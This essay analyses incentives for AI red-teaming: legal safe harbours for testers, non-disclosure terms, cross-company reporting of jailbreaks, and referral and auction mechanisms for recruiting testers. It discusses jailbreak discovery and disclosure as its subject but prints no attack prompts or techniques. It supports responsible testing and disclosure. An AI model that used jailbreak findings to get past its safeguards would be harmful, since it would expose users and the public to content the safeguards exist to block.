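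Testers who try to make a model produce harmful output often break the company's terms of service. The company could suspend their accounts or sue them. In the United States, it might sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers unauthorised access to computers, or under the part of copyright law that forbids bypassing technical protections.

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, knew of suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. They argue that the threat pushes researchers towards less sensitive topics and makes them reluctant to share results. They ask companies for two commitments:

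- A legal safe harbour: the company won't sue people who test in good faith and follow its disclosure rules.
- A technical safe harbour: the company will make reasonable efforts not to penalise their accounts, and will offer an appeal if it does.

Some companies already protected people who looked for conventional security flaws. But Meta and Anthropic kept "sole discretion" to decide who was acting in good faith, so testers had to rely on the company's goodwill, as they do for payment. The proposal would take that final say away from the company.

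Longpre and colleagues argue that attackers couldn't gain legal protection just by claiming to be researchers, because the protection depends on what a person did. Anyone who misused a flaw or published it too soon would lose it. Deciding whether to suspend an account is harder, because a company has to act before it knows what the user intends. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or non-profit organisations vouch for testers and take responsibility for any misuse. A company's promise also can't protect testers from criminal law, which in some places bans generating certain images for any purpose.

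Legal threats ranked 15th among the 16 difficulties in the survey of bug hunters, perhaps because software testers often already have a safe harbour, which they rated the fourth most important of ten benefits of bug bounties. People who stay away for fear of the law wouldn't have been in the sample. AI testers may worry more, because their work more often breaks a company's rules.

Companies have adopted parts of the proposal. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to some research on model safety after reading an early draft, though its limits remained unclear. In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) introduced a standard safe harbour for AI research that companies can adopt. It covers AI safety as well as security, according to CyberScoop, which compares it to the US Justice Department's 2022 decision not to prosecute good-faith security research. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) wrote in *A Safe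 Harbor for AI Researchers* that Congress had encouraged companies to protect security researchers but not yet AI safety researchers. In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave still thought it was unclear whether existing protections covered jailbreaks.

### The dispute over non-disclosure agreements

OpenAI and Anthropic have good reason to require non-disclosure agreements in their private biology programmes, because publishing a working jailbreak before the company blocks it could help people obtain instructions for a weapon.

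Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that reason but argue that the agreements go much further than it requires. The agreements can cover flaws that the company has already fixed, and don't clearly allow testers to warn governments or other affected companies. Such terms also hide bad decisions. A sponsor that underpays usually risks its reputation, but testers can't compare their treatment if none of them may discuss it. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers, so both writers have a professional interest in better terms. They also have first-hand experience of the system.

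Nondisclosure agreements can give testers a reason to publish their findings instead of reporting them. Suppose a tester thinks her jailbreak has a 30% chance of winning $10,000, and that publishing it would bring her $4,000 worth of work. If she signs, she can expect $3,000 and loses the right to publish even if the company rejects her report, so she would do better to publish. If she could report the jailbreak and publish an account of it after 90 days, she could expect up to $7,000, and the company would learn of the problem before the public did.

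Anthropic already offers something like this for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Anyone can use the channel without signing an agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish once they agree on the timing with Anthropic. But the company doesn't pay for these reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute its openness to pressure from the US government over Fable 5 rather than to any difference in risk. I find this only partly convincing, because people can repair a vulnerable program, but instructions for a biological weapon stay dangerous after the company blocks the jailbreak.

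They recommend agreements that keep harmful outputs and full prompts confidential permanently but let testers describe their work in general terms once the flaw is fixed or a deadline passes. Even a general description may help attackers. One of the two writers took part in research that found many universal jailbreaks by combining simple, public techniques, so naming the right combination could be enough. A reviewer might have to approve the description within a set time, so that the company can't delay it forever. The case for letting testers tell governments and other companies in confidence is stronger, since that doesn't require publication.

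### Flaws shared by several companies

According to Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, someone who finds a jailbreak that works on many companies' models could need a day or more to report it to a dozen organisations. Their tool, FLARE-AI, asks for as few as six pieces of information and prepares one report for every affected developer. When it launched in July 2026, it was a demonstration that could deliver reports to only a few organisations.

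FLARE-AI follows a 2025 proposal by Longpre and others for a standard report, legal protection and a centre to coordinate disclosure (Stanford HAI, *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws*, 2025). Longpre and others also urge governments to explore rules on disclosure and to favour systems open to outside evaluation when they buy AI, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute. Software has had a comparable centre, CERT/CC, since 1988. It receives reports, contacts the affected companies, and arranges confidentiality while they make repairs. AI companies have started to exchange information through the Frontier Model Forum, though Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the forum to publish how much the companies share.

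Testers can lose money when companies share findings with each other. Suppose three companies would each pay $10,000 for the same jailbreak. If the first passes it to the others, they can truthfully say they already know about it and decline to pay, so the tester loses $20,000. She therefore has a reason to approach each company separately, or to delay reporting to the first until she has tested the rest. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's proposed clearinghouse would avoid this by notifying all the companies at once and paying a bounty from money they contribute. The bounty would have to increase with the number of models the jailbreak affects, or testers would still earn more by reporting to each company separately.

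A clearinghouse would also hold many unfixed flaws, which would make it a more tempting target for a dishonest employee than any single company. It would need at least the controls that HackerOne promised after 2022, and it should give each company only the details about its own models.

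## Paying people to recruit other testers

Testers can keep people to themselves as well as findings. Suppose a sponsor offers $10,000 to the first person who finds a particular flaw. Ana has a 2% chance of finding it. Her friend Ben, whom the sponsor doesn't know, has a 20% chance but hasn't heard of the bounty. If both find the flaw, they split the money. As long as Ana says nothing to Ben, she can expect:

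0.02 × $10,000 = $200

If she tells him, she gets the whole prize only when he fails:

(0.02 × 0.8 × $10,000) + (0.02 × 0.2 × $5,000) = $180

Telling Ben about the reward would raise the chance that somebody finds the flaw from 2% to 21.6%, but it would cost Ana $20. *On bitcoin and red balloons* (Babaioff, Dobzinski and colleagues, 2012) describes the same conflict wherever only people who have heard about a reward can compete for it.

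A referral reward gives Ana a reason to speak up. Suppose the sponsor pays the finder $5,000 and pays $2,500 to whoever recruited the finder. Ana can now expect $100 if she searches alone. If she recruits Ben, she can expect $90 from her own search, plus $2,500 times the 19.8% chance that Ben wins (counting a tie as half a win):

$90 + (0.198 × $2,500) = $585

Ana's money comes out of Ben's prize, though. He could have expected $1,980 from a $10,000 prize but can expect only $990 from a $5,000 one. If the search would take him 40 hours and he values his time at $30 an hour, it costs him $1,200. He turns the invitation down, and Ana earns nothing from having sent it. The sponsor can avoid this by leaving the finder's prize alone and paying the recruiter extra:

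| Payment rule | Ana, if she keeps quiet | Ana, if she recruits Ben | Ben | Sponsor's expected payment to both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 to the finder | $200 | $180 | $1,980 | $2,160 |
| $5,000 to the finder, $2,500 to the recruiter | $100 | $585 | $990 | $1,575 |
| $10,000 to the finder, $1,000 to the recruiter | $200 | $378 | $1,980 | $2,358 |

The last rule costs the sponsor $783 more than the second on average, but Ben still has a good reason to search.

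In theory, an even smaller bonus would do. Recruiting Ben costs Ana money only when both of them find the flaw. If p is her own chance of finding it and F is the finder's prize, she gains by recruiting him once the referral reward exceeds:

p × F ÷ (2 − p)

Ben's chance of finding the flaw doesn't appear in the formula because it changes Ana's loss and gain in the same proportion. The threshold is about $101 for Ana, but it rises to $1,111 for a recruiter with a 20% chance of finding the flaw herself and $3,333 for one with a 50% chance. Strong testers therefore need the largest referral rewards, and they are probably the people who know other strong testers.

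### MIT's balloon hunt

The best-known referral reward comes from the DARPA Network Challenge of 2009. DARPA, the US military's research agency, placed ten red weather balloons at undisclosed locations around the continental United States, and teams competed to find all ten first. A team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) budgeted $4,000 for each balloon. It offered $2,000 to the balloon's finder, $1,000 to whoever had recruited the finder, $500 to that person's recruiter, and so on up the chain.

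This halving rule can never cost more than $4,000 per balloon. The finder takes half the money, the recruiter takes half of what is left, and each further person takes half of the new remainder, so something always remains. If there are r people in the chain, the total is:

$4,000 × (1/2 + 1/4 + … + 1/2^r) = $4,000 × (1 − 1/2^r)

A chain of four people costs $3,750 and a chain of ten costs about $3,996.

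The finder gets $2,000 however long the chain is, so nobody loses by joining through a friend's link instead of the team's website. The rule lets a finder earn more by inventing recruits, as Pickard, Rahwan and colleagues, who were members of the team, acknowledge in *Time Critical Social Mobilization* (2010). Their data showed no successful attempt to do this.

Almost 4,400 people joined in about 36 hours before the challenge began. The team found all ten balloons in 8 hours and 52 minutes and won. About 4,000 teams had entered, although DARPA's report counted only 50 to 100 as serious.

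The team's records of who recruited whom formed 845 referral trees. Each tree started with someone who had joined without another volunteer's link, and roughly four in five people were recruited by another volunteer. The largest tree contained 602 people, and the deepest had 14 levels. Money can't fully explain the longest chains, since the first person in a chain of 14 would earn only about 24 cents if the last person found a balloon.

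Among participants who were recruited by someone or recruited someone themselves, 56% brought in no one else. The figure was 91% in an earlier study of an online newsletter that offered people a chance in a lottery for recommending it. The difference may have little to do with the payment rule, because hunting balloons for a day is more exciting than subscribing to a newsletter. MIT's reputation may also have helped. The win shows that a team using the halving rule can recruit thousands of people very quickly, but it doesn't show how many would have joined under another rule.

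### When everybody recruits

Pickard and colleagues also asked whether recruiting was in each person's interest, under two opposite assumptions. In the first, every newcomer searches where nobody else would have looked. Recruits then take nothing away from their recruiter, so she should invite everyone she knows.

In the second case, someone is certain to find the balloon eventually, and each new participant lowers everyone else's chance of finding it. Each person still gains by recruiting as long as everyone else recruits too and no single recruitment tree contains more than half of the participants.

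People can end up worse off as a result. Suppose three people are looking for a balloon, and two of them each have one friend they could recruit. Everyone who joins is equally likely to find it. The expected earnings of the two possible recruiters are:

| | The other doesn't recruit | The other recruits |
|---|---|---|
| She doesn't recruit | $667 | $500 |
| She recruits | $750 | $600 |

Each of the two testers earns more by recruiting, whatever the other does. But if both recruit, each expects to earn $600, compared with $667 if neither does. A sponsor in a hurry would still prefer five searchers to three.

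A search for AI flaws probably falls between the two assumptions. Ben might find a flaw that Ana would have found anyway, but much of his value comes from finding flaws she would have missed.

### How the reward grows with the length of the chain

The MIT team had a public website, so anyone could join directly. *Query Incentive Networks* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2005) studied a harder case, in which a request can travel only from one acquaintance to the next. *On Threshold Behavior in Query Incentive Networks*, by Arcaute, Kirsch and colleagues, later extended the results.

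In the model, a sponsor offers the people it knows a reward for an answer. Anyone who has the answer claims the reward, and anyone who doesn't can offer part of it to her own acquaintances and keep the rest if the winning answer comes back through her. One person in n has the answer, and each person can ask b new people on average.

Each middleman decides how much to keep. Suppose Ana is choosing between two offers, and the more generous one costs her $10 more but takes the request one level further. As long as the answer is unlikely to be found, the extra level multiplies her chance of being paid by about b.

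- If b is 3, she prefers the generous offer once it leaves her more than $5, because tripling her chance of getting $5 is worth as much to her as the original chance of getting $15.
- If b is 1.5, the generous offer has to leave her more than $20.

Whoever makes an offer to Ana has to cover the amount she insists on keeping. When b is 1.5, each additional level therefore adds twice as much cost as the last, going from $10 to $20 to $40. When b is 3, the added cost halves with each level until little remains except the small cost of passing an answer back. At the threshold, where b is 2, the added cost stays the same.

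The chain doesn't have to be very long. If everyone can ask three others, a request reaches about 1,000 people in six steps and a million in 13, so an answer that is a thousand times rarer needs a chain only about twice as long. When b is above 2, the reward grows in proportion to the length of the chain, and so to the logarithm of n. When b is between 1 and 2, the reward grows as a power of n, which is much faster. If that power were one half, an answer a thousand times rarer would need a reward about 32 times as large.

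On a single chain, where each person can ask only one other person, the reward grows even faster, like the factorial of n. If b is below 1, the request will probably die out before it reaches anyone with a rare answer, and no reward can prevent that.

Cebrián, Coviello and colleagues (2012), in *Finding red balloons with split contracts*, analysed rules like MIT's. In a split contract, the finder gets a stated reward and each recruiter gets a fraction of what the next person down the chain gets. A recruiter's pay therefore rises with her recruit's pay. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, by contrast, she earns whatever she holds back from the people below her. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2013), in *Sybil-proof Mechanisms in Query Incentive Networks*, summarise what this achieves:

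| Average number of people each person can ask (b) | Reward for a fixed chance of success: middlemen set the offers | Reward for a fixed chance of success: split contracts | Reward for near-certain success: either rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 2 | Grows with the logarithm of n | Grows with the logarithm of n | Grows as a power of n |
| Between 1 and 2 | Grows as a power of n | Grows with the logarithm of n | Grows as a power of n |

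A near-certain answer is expensive because the last few levels of recruiting add little to the chance of getting one. If one more level raises that chance from 90% to 95%, Ana will spend the extra $10 only if she still keeps at least $180. Chen and colleagues propose a scheme that pays mainly the finder and the finder's recruiter. Its cost grows no faster than the square of the number of levels, even when success must be nearly certain.

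These results describe how rewards grow, not how many dollars a search would cost, and they assume that people calculate their best offer exactly. Still, they give a sponsor a reason to set the finder's reward, as MIT did, instead of letting recruiters bargain over it. They also suggest using referral rewards to find someone who can break a model, but not relying on them to reach everyone who can.

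### Recruiting people with ideas

Spotting a balloon takes no special skill, but Duhaime, Bond and colleagues (2019), in *Recruiting Hay to Find Needles*, tried a similar reward on a task closer to red-teaming. They tested it on MIT's Climate CoLab, a website where anyone can propose ways to deal with climate change. The site runs annual contests in which experts choose the finalists, and it typically awards $10,000 to one grand prize winner.

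In April 2014, the researchers launched a "Social Network Prize". Anyone could enter an email address and receive a personal link to share. If someone who joined through the link won the grand prize, the link's owner would get $1,000, the owner's recruiter $500, that person's recruiter $250, and so on. The winner would still get $10,000. Because the referral payments halved at each step, they could not add up to more than $2,000, and CoLab paid no referral money unless a recruit won.

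Duhaime and colleagues wanted to reach beyond the friends of existing members. A reward for direct recruits gives Ana a reason to tell people who might have a good idea. If she also earns from her recruits' recruits, she has a reason to tell people who have no ideas but might know somebody who does. Earlier research on 166 innovation contests found that many of the best solutions came from people whose expertise lay outside the problem's field, such as a chemist solving a problem in biology.

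More than 36,000 people clicked on a link, and over 1,000 created links of their own. Only 351 became new members, or about one for every hundred people who clicked. The researchers ran the prize again in 2015 and 2016, but most of the data come from 2014, when staff publicised it most. They compared the recruits with all other members up to July 2017:

| | Recruits | Other members |
|---|---|---|
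| Members | 351 | 78,039 |
| Wrote a proposal | 57 (16.2%) | 1,227 (1.6%) |
| Became finalists | 16 (4.6%) | 228 (0.29%) |
| Won | 9 (2.6%) | 120 (0.15%) |
| Share of authors who became finalists | 28.1% | 18.6% |

Recruits were ten times as likely as other members to write a proposal. This difference may reflect people's reasons for joining more than their ability. The recruits arrived through a page about a competition, while many other members may have signed up only to read or vote.

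The last row is a fairer test of quality, because it compares only people who entered. Recruits did better there too, but the gap could be due to chance (p = 0.074). The recruits' proposals were probably at least as good as the other entrants'.

It is harder to tell whether the referral reward brought them in. CoLab's staff, who couldn't win the referral money, also posted links on the website, in messages to members and on social media, much as they publicised everything else. Of the 351 recruits, 309 came through a staff link or an existing member, and Duhaime and colleagues don't separate the two. Some of these people had responded to ordinary publicity. There was also no control group, so nobody knows how many would have joined without the prize.

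The other 42 were recruited by someone who had also been recruited. Five of them wrote proposals, three became finalists and two won. One of the winners received the 2014 grand prize, which triggered the referral payments. Of the 52 authors recruited directly by staff or existing members, 13 became finalists. Three out of five is a much better rate than 13 out of 52, but with so few people the difference could easily be luck (p = 0.129).

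In a survey, 80% of the recruits who replied lived outside the United States, compared with 54% of respondents overall. Only 55 recruits replied, but all eight finalists among them lived abroad. This may be the most encouraging result for a sponsor that needs testers who speak other languages or know other cultures.

CoLab linked recruits to recruiters with browser cookies, so it didn't count someone who saw a link and later found the site through a search engine on a different browser. A bounty programme could likewise miss Ana's referral if she told Ben about it and he signed up a month later on his work computer. Asking each new tester who told them about the programme would catch some of these cases.

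### Recruiters who stop searching

Referral income can make a recruiter work less. With prizes of $5,000 for the finder and $2,500 for the recruiter, Ana expects $585 if she recruits Ben and searches as well. If she recruits him and then does nothing, she expects:

0.2 × $2,500 = $500

Her own search is therefore worth $85 to her, down from $100 before she recruited Ben. Ben would otherwise have won some of the prizes she might win, and she would have received $2,500 for each of those without doing any work. The sponsor loses little if Ana stops searching, because she had only a 2% chance, but it would lose a lot if a skilled tester with many recruits stopped.

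Kandhway and Kotnis (2016), in *Game Theoretic Analysis of Tree Based Referrals for Crowd Sensing Social Systems*, modelled this with equally skilled people who compete for a stream of tasks and choose how hard to work. Under the halving rule, a person gets half the reward for a task she completes, a quarter for one that her direct recruit completes, and so on. People with no recruits work hardest. By the researchers' formula, each direct recruit who has no recruits of his own lowers the recruiter's effort by a quarter of that maximum:

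| Direct recruits | Recruiter's effort, compared with someone who has none |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 75% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 25% |
| 4 or more | 0% |

The researchers also found that total effort levels off as the tree grows, and they blame recruiters who live off other people's work. But their formula would produce much the same pattern without any referral income. Let E be the sum of everyone's effort on the scale in the table, so that a person with no recruits counts as 1. The total effort that people put in is then proportional to:

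finder's share of the reward × (E − 1) ÷ E

Someone with four recruits counts as 0, so the five people together have an E of 4, and the last part of the formula is 75%. If nobody earned anything from recruits, E would be 5 and the last part would be 80%. The recruiter's idleness reduces total effort by only about 6%, because the others partly make up for it. In this model, cutting the finder's share from all of the reward to half reduces total effort by 50%, which is another argument for paying referral rewards on top of the finder's full reward.

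The model is little help in judging whether recruiting is worthwhile, because it assumes that everyone has the same skills. Under that assumption, two people competing for the full reward would put in more total effort than any number competing for half of it, so the sponsor would seem to need no recruits. But a chemist and a speaker of Tamil are likely to find different flaws in a language model, so a sponsor can gain from having both even if the total hours stay the same. Kandhway and Kotnis also did not test their predictions on real people, and a recruiter who enjoys finding flaws may well carry on regardless.

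As a precaution, the sponsor can limit how long referral income lasts. If it pays Ana only for Ben's first valid finding, or only for what he finds in his first six months, she still has a good reason to recruit him. After that, her income depends on her own work or on recruiting someone new.

### How AI flaws differ from balloons

Very few people who sign up for a bounty ever find a payable flaw, so it matters a great deal what the referral reward is for. If a sponsor pays $10 for each new account, a recruiter earns the most by posting her link everywhere. If the sponsor instead pays her $1,000 when a recruit submits a valid finding, a stranger with a 0.1% chance of success is worth an average of $1 to her. Someone with about a 20% chance is worth about $200, which gives her a strong reason to spend an evening persuading that person to join.

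Sponsors can also pay the newcomers themselves, as Gray Swan did in its 2025 contest. The payments may have encouraged people to try the contest, but Gray Swan offered no prize for recruiting them.

Even when the sponsor pays only for valid findings, a recruiter may post a link to strangers as well as calling Ben, because posting it takes almost no effort. If 1,000 strangers join and half of them send one report each, the sponsor has 500 reports to check. If each check costs $100, the sponsor spends $50,000, and with a 0.1% chance of success per recruit, it can expect about one valid finding. The MIT team was looking for ten balloons, and each report gave a location that was either right or wrong. A sponsor that adds referral rewards to an open bounty should probably limit how many reports a new account can send, as GitHub does.

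The proof that the halving rule stays within budget also covers only the cost of each balloon. The MIT team could budget for the total because it knew there were ten. Nobody knows how many flaws a model has, so a sponsor that applies the rule to each flaw still has to cap the number it will pay for. It also has to budget for referral payments on top of the finder's reward. If the finder gets $10,000 and the people up the referral chain get $1,000, $500, $250 and so on, the sponsor should set aside $12,000 per flaw.

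Private programmes can pay for referrals without disclosing their test questions. OpenAI and Anthropic would not want strangers passing round the questions from their biology programmes, but people making referrals only need to share a link to the application form, and the sponsor can vet whoever applies. A student who would never qualify might know a lecturer who knows the right virologist, and paying everyone in the chain gives the student a reason to pass on the link. Anthropic's testers could share such a link without breaking their non-disclosure agreements, which allow them to mention the programme. The sponsor should make clear that a referral doesn't improve an applicant's chance of admission, and should pay only if the recruit gets in and finds something.

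## Getting testers to reveal whom they know

A sponsor that offers Ana a fixed referral reward has to guess how much will persuade her to invite others. The right amount depends on what her own work is worth and on whom she could bring in, and she knows both better than the sponsor does. Some researchers have therefore looked for rules that set the reward from the prices people ask and the invitations they send. *Emerging Methods of Auction Design in Social Networks* (Guo and Hao, 2021) calls such rules diffusion auctions, because news of the sale spreads from one participant to the next. Most papers on them concern a seller with one item, but the same reasoning works in reverse for a sponsor hiring one tester.

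### What a tester can hide

*Mechanism Design in Social Networks* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2017) models each participant as having two pieces of private information. For a tester, these are the lowest fee she would accept, c, and the set of people she could invite, r. She can ask for any fee and invite all, some or none of the people in r. She cannot invite people she doesn't know. *Incentive-Compatible Diffusion Auctions* (2020) makes the same assumption, which rules out fake identities.

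A mechanism is incentive-compatible in this setting if asking for c and inviting everyone in r earns a tester at least as much as anything else she could do, whatever the others do. This is harder to achieve than honesty about prices alone, because Ana can keep Ben out of the competition by not inviting him.

But guaranteeing that testers earn "at least as much" by inviting others is weak, because a sponsor can meet that guarantee by considering only testers it already knows. Nobody's earnings then depend on whom they invite. *Strategyproofness and Monotone Allocation of Auction in Social Networks* (2025) calls such a rule degenerate.

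### Hiring one tester

Suppose a sponsor wants one person to test a model for two weeks, and any of four people would do the job equally well. The sponsor knows Ana, who would accept $9,000, and Dev, who would accept $8,000. Ana also knows Ben, who would accept $3,000, and Cai, who would accept $5,000.

Without referrals, the sponsor can hire the cheaper of its two contacts and pay him the other's price, so Dev gets the job for $9,000. He has no reason to exaggerate his price, because it affects whether he is hired but not how much he is paid.

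The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) rule extends this idea to referrals. The sponsor hires the cheapest person and pays each participant the amount by which their presence lowers the cost to everyone else:

(lowest cost if they stay away) − (cost that others bear if they take part)

If Ben stays away, Cai does the job at a cost of $5,000. If Ben takes part, nobody else bears any cost, so he gets $5,000. If Ana stays away, Ben and Cai never hear about the job, and Dev does it at a cost of $8,000. If she takes part, Ben does it for $3,000, so she gets the difference, which is also $5,000. The sponsor pays $10,000 in total, which is more than it would have spent on Dev, even though it has found someone who would work for $3,000.

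Li and colleagues designed the information diffusion mechanism to solve this problem, and Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2022), in *Task Allocation on Networks with Execution Uncertainty*, restate it for hiring. The sponsor identifies the cheapest tester, here Ben, and everyone without whom he could not have heard about the job, here only Ana. Starting with the person closest to it, the sponsor hires the first one who would be the cheapest if the next person in the chain had stayed away. Ana fails this test because Cai is cheaper than she is, so Ben gets the job. The payments are:

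- Ben: the lowest price without him = $5,000
- Ana: the lowest price without her − the lowest price without Ben = $8,000 − $5,000 = $3,000

The sponsor pays $8,000, which is $1,000 less than it would have paid Dev.

| Rule and invitations | Ana | Ben | Cai | Dev | Sponsor pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No referrals | $0 | – | – | $9,000 | $9,000 |
| VCG, Ana invites both | $5,000 | $5,000 | $0 | $0 | $10,000 |
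| Information diffusion, Ana invites both | $3,000 | $5,000 | $0 | $0 | $8,000 |
| Information diffusion, Ana invites only Ben | $0 | $8,000 | – | $0 | $8,000 |
| Information diffusion, Ana invites only Cai | $0 | – | $8,000 | $0 | $8,000 |

Ana earns nothing if she invites only one friend. If she invites only Ben, for instance, the lowest price without him is Dev's $8,000, the same as without her.

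### Why one good contact earns nothing

The sponsor's total is the same in the last three rows because the intermediate prices cancel. With two recruiters and a hired tester in a chain, let P₁ be the lowest price without the first person, P₂ the lowest without the second, and P₃ the lowest without the third. The payments add up to:

(P₁ − P₂) + (P₂ − P₃) + P₃ = P₁

The sponsor therefore pays what the best person outside the first recruiter's branch would have charged. Li and colleagues prove the equivalent result for a seller, who never earns less with referrals than without them.

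When Cai is invited as well as Ben, Cai's price limits what Ben can charge. The $3,000 that Ben loses goes to Ana, so the sponsor saves nothing. In effect, Ana earns her $3,000 for introducing Cai, who doesn't get the job.

A person with a single excellent contact gets no such reward. Suppose five people stand in a line between the sponsor and Ben, each charging more than Dev, and nobody else is available. VCG would pay each of the five $5,000 and Ben $8,000, for a total of $33,000. The information diffusion mechanism would pay Ben $8,000 and the five nothing. They would neither lose nor gain by passing on the invitation, whereas the halving rule would pay them all. *A Truthful Referral Auction Over Networks* (Zhang and Tang, 2023) deals with such cases by assuming that people are kind enough to invite others when they have nothing to gain. That may be true when they only have to forward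 a link, but it is less likely if Ana has to spend an evening persuading Ben.

Ana also loses her reward if Dev knows Ben too, because the sponsor could then reach Ben without her. It would pay Ben $5,000 and nobody else anything. *Probabilistic Mechanism Design in Diffusion Auctions* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that very few people in a social network are indispensable for reaching someone else. Red-teamers who meet at the same conferences probably have many contacts in common, so most of them could expect no reward for revealing them.

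*Incentivize Diffusion with Fair Rewards* (2019) proposes paying everyone who helped reach the winner. In an example network that Zhang and Tang use to compare rules, this method pays four people a total of 3.75 units, while the information diffusion mechanism pays two people a total of 5.

### What the sponsor has to give up

The information diffusion mechanism doesn't always hire the cheapest tester. Suppose Ana would accept $4,500 instead of $9,000. She would then be the cheapest if Ben stayed away, so she gets the job at Dev's price of $8,000, even though Ben would do it for $3,000.

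Insisting on Ben would be expensive. Ana could have kept quiet about him, taken the job at $8,000 and made $3,500, so the sponsor has to pay her at least that much for the introduction. If the payment rises as her stated cost falls, she will understate her cost. She could claim a cost of barely more than $3,000 without having to do the job, so to keep her honest the sponsor has to pay her $5,000 whatever she says. By the same reasoning, it has to pay Ben $4,500, because he could ask for anything up to Ana's price and still be the cheapest. The total is $9,500, so if the work is worth $8,000 to the sponsor, it loses $1,500.

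Zhang, Zhang and Zhao use a similar case to prove that no rule can always do all of the following:

- hire the best person
- make honesty everyone's best choice
- leave nobody worse off for joining
- keep the sponsor from paying more than the work is worth

Li and colleagues prove that VCG satisfies the first three, so Zhang and Tang's stronger claim that these three conflict even without a limit on spending can't be right.

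Zhang and Tang's own proposal does not ensure that testers ask for their true costs. The sponsor always hires the cheapest tester and pays recruiters much as before. With the original prices, Ben would again get $5,000 and Ana $3,000. But if Ana asked for $3,001 instead of $9,000, Ben would still get the job, and he would earn only $3,001 while Ana would earn $4,999. The information diffusion mechanism discourages this lie because it would win Ana the job and pay her $8,000 for work that costs her $9,000.

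Zhang and Tang aren't worried about such lies, because the sponsor still pays $8,000. Ben might be worried, because he makes a profit of only $1. The strategy also requires Ana to know Ben's price. If she guesses $2,900, she gets the job and loses $1,000.

Zhang, Li and colleagues use a lottery. They describe a sale, but a sponsor could apply the same rule to a contract that pays $10,000. Suppose it knows only Ana, at the original price of $9,000, and Ana knows only Ben. The contract is worth $1,000 to her and $7,000 to him. Ben wins it with a probability equal to the difference as a share of $10,000, which is 60%. If he wins, he pays the average of the two values, $4,000, and that money goes to Ana. Her expected gain is:

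(0.4 × $1,000) + (0.6 × $4,000) = $2,800

If she doesn't invite Ben, she makes $1,000. If she invites him but claims the job would cost her only $5,000, she wins the contract 80% of the time and Ben pays her $6,000 the other 20%, so she expects just $2,000. Claiming a lower cost gives her a better chance of the contract but a smaller chance of the referral money, and the two effects balance exactly when she reports her true cost.

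The information diffusion mechanism would always give this job to Ana, whose cost is $9,000. The lottery reduces the average cost of the work to $5,400, but the sponsor doesn't share in the saving because it spends $10,000 either way. A version for larger networks charges the first person in the chain a fee when there are rival candidates outside her branch, so the sponsor can recover some money.

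Testers lose nothing by inviting everyone they know under any of these rules, provided that the assumptions hold:

| Rule | Hires the best tester | Honest prices | Sponsor's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | Always | Yes | Can exceed the value of the work |
| Information diffusion | Not always | Yes | Never more than without referrals |
| Zhang and Tang's rule | Always | No | Never more than without referrals |
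| Lottery | Not always, but with a guaranteed average | Yes | Never more than the work is worth |

The lottery's guarantee is strong only when the best candidate is worth close to the maximum. The average result is at least half as good as hiring her every time if she is worth the maximum, but the guarantee falls to a tenth if she is worth a fifth of it. The lottery also relies on people caring only about their average earnings. A sponsor would probably struggle to explain why it picked someone by lot to test a dangerous model when it had already found a better tester.

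### Testers with different skills

All these examples assume that the four people would do equally good work. If they wouldn't, the sponsor has to consider skill as well as price, and a tester can win the job by exaggerating her ability. Zhang, Zhang and Zhao show that the information diffusion mechanism then fails. Their remedy is to choose a tester by what people claim but pay her by what she delivers:

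value of the finished work − net value that the best alternative without her would have provided

Net value here means the expected value of the work minus its cost.

Suppose the work is worth an average of $12,000 whoever does it. Ben's work is worth $24,000 half the time and nothing the other half, while the other three are reliable. Without him, Cai would provide a net value of $12,000 − $5,000 = $7,000. Ben therefore gets $17,000 if he succeeds and pays the sponsor $7,000 if he fails. He still averages $5,000, and Ana still gets $3,000. The sponsor ends up $4,000 ahead in both cases, so Ben carries all the risk.

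A bounty hunter who usually finds nothing would owe money after most searches. The rule leaves her no worse off on average, but few people could afford to work that way. The rule also requires the sponsor to put a dollar value on the finished work, which is hard when the flaw can't be fixed or when people disagree about the harm.

### Hiring several people

Extending these rules to several jobs is difficult because inviting a friend can change which of the recruiter's rivals get hired. *Combinatorial Procurement Auction in Social Networks* (Guo, Hao and Li, 2022) gives an example in which a buyer needs four units of work. One supplier can't get hired at any price if she keeps her contacts to herself. If she invites them and understates her cost, their arrival pushes out a rival, and she gets hired at a profit. The paper finds that two earlier mechanisms for selling several items also reward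 dishonesty.

Guo and colleagues avoid the problem by dividing the network into separate markets. Within each market, asking for less or inviting fewer people never lowers a supplier's chance of getting work, and the buyer pays her the highest price at which she would still have been hired. However, they assume that everyone knows which tasks each supplier can do, and a red-teaming sponsor seldom knows that about strangers.

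Spending is also harder to control with several hires. With one job, the sponsor can set a maximum price and treat it as a rival bid. In the first example, a maximum of $6,000 would leave Ben with $5,000 and cut Ana's reward to $1,000. With several hires, the sponsor has to choose which combination of people to hire on a fixed budget. *Budget Feasible Mechanisms* (Singer, 2010) shows that a mechanism that makes honest bidding the best strategy can then guarantee the buyer a fixed share of the best possible value, provided that each new hire adds less value the more people are already hired. Red-teaming probably fits this condition, since testers' findings overlap. Without a condition of this kind, the result can be arbitrarily bad.

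Singer's buyer wants as much value as the budget allows. If the sponsor instead wants the largest gain after payments, *From Welfare to Utility* (2026) shows that no mechanism can guarantee any share of that gain unless the sponsor starts with some idea of people's costs, which records of past fees would help provide. For budgets combined with referrals, Guo and colleagues mention only one earlier study, whose guarantee is logarithmic and so weakens as the problem grows.

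### Sharing the value of what a group finds

A bounty sponsor, which doesn't ask people to name a price, could wait for the findings and divide their value among the contributors. The standard method is the Shapley value, which gives each person the average of what they add across every order in which people could have joined the group.

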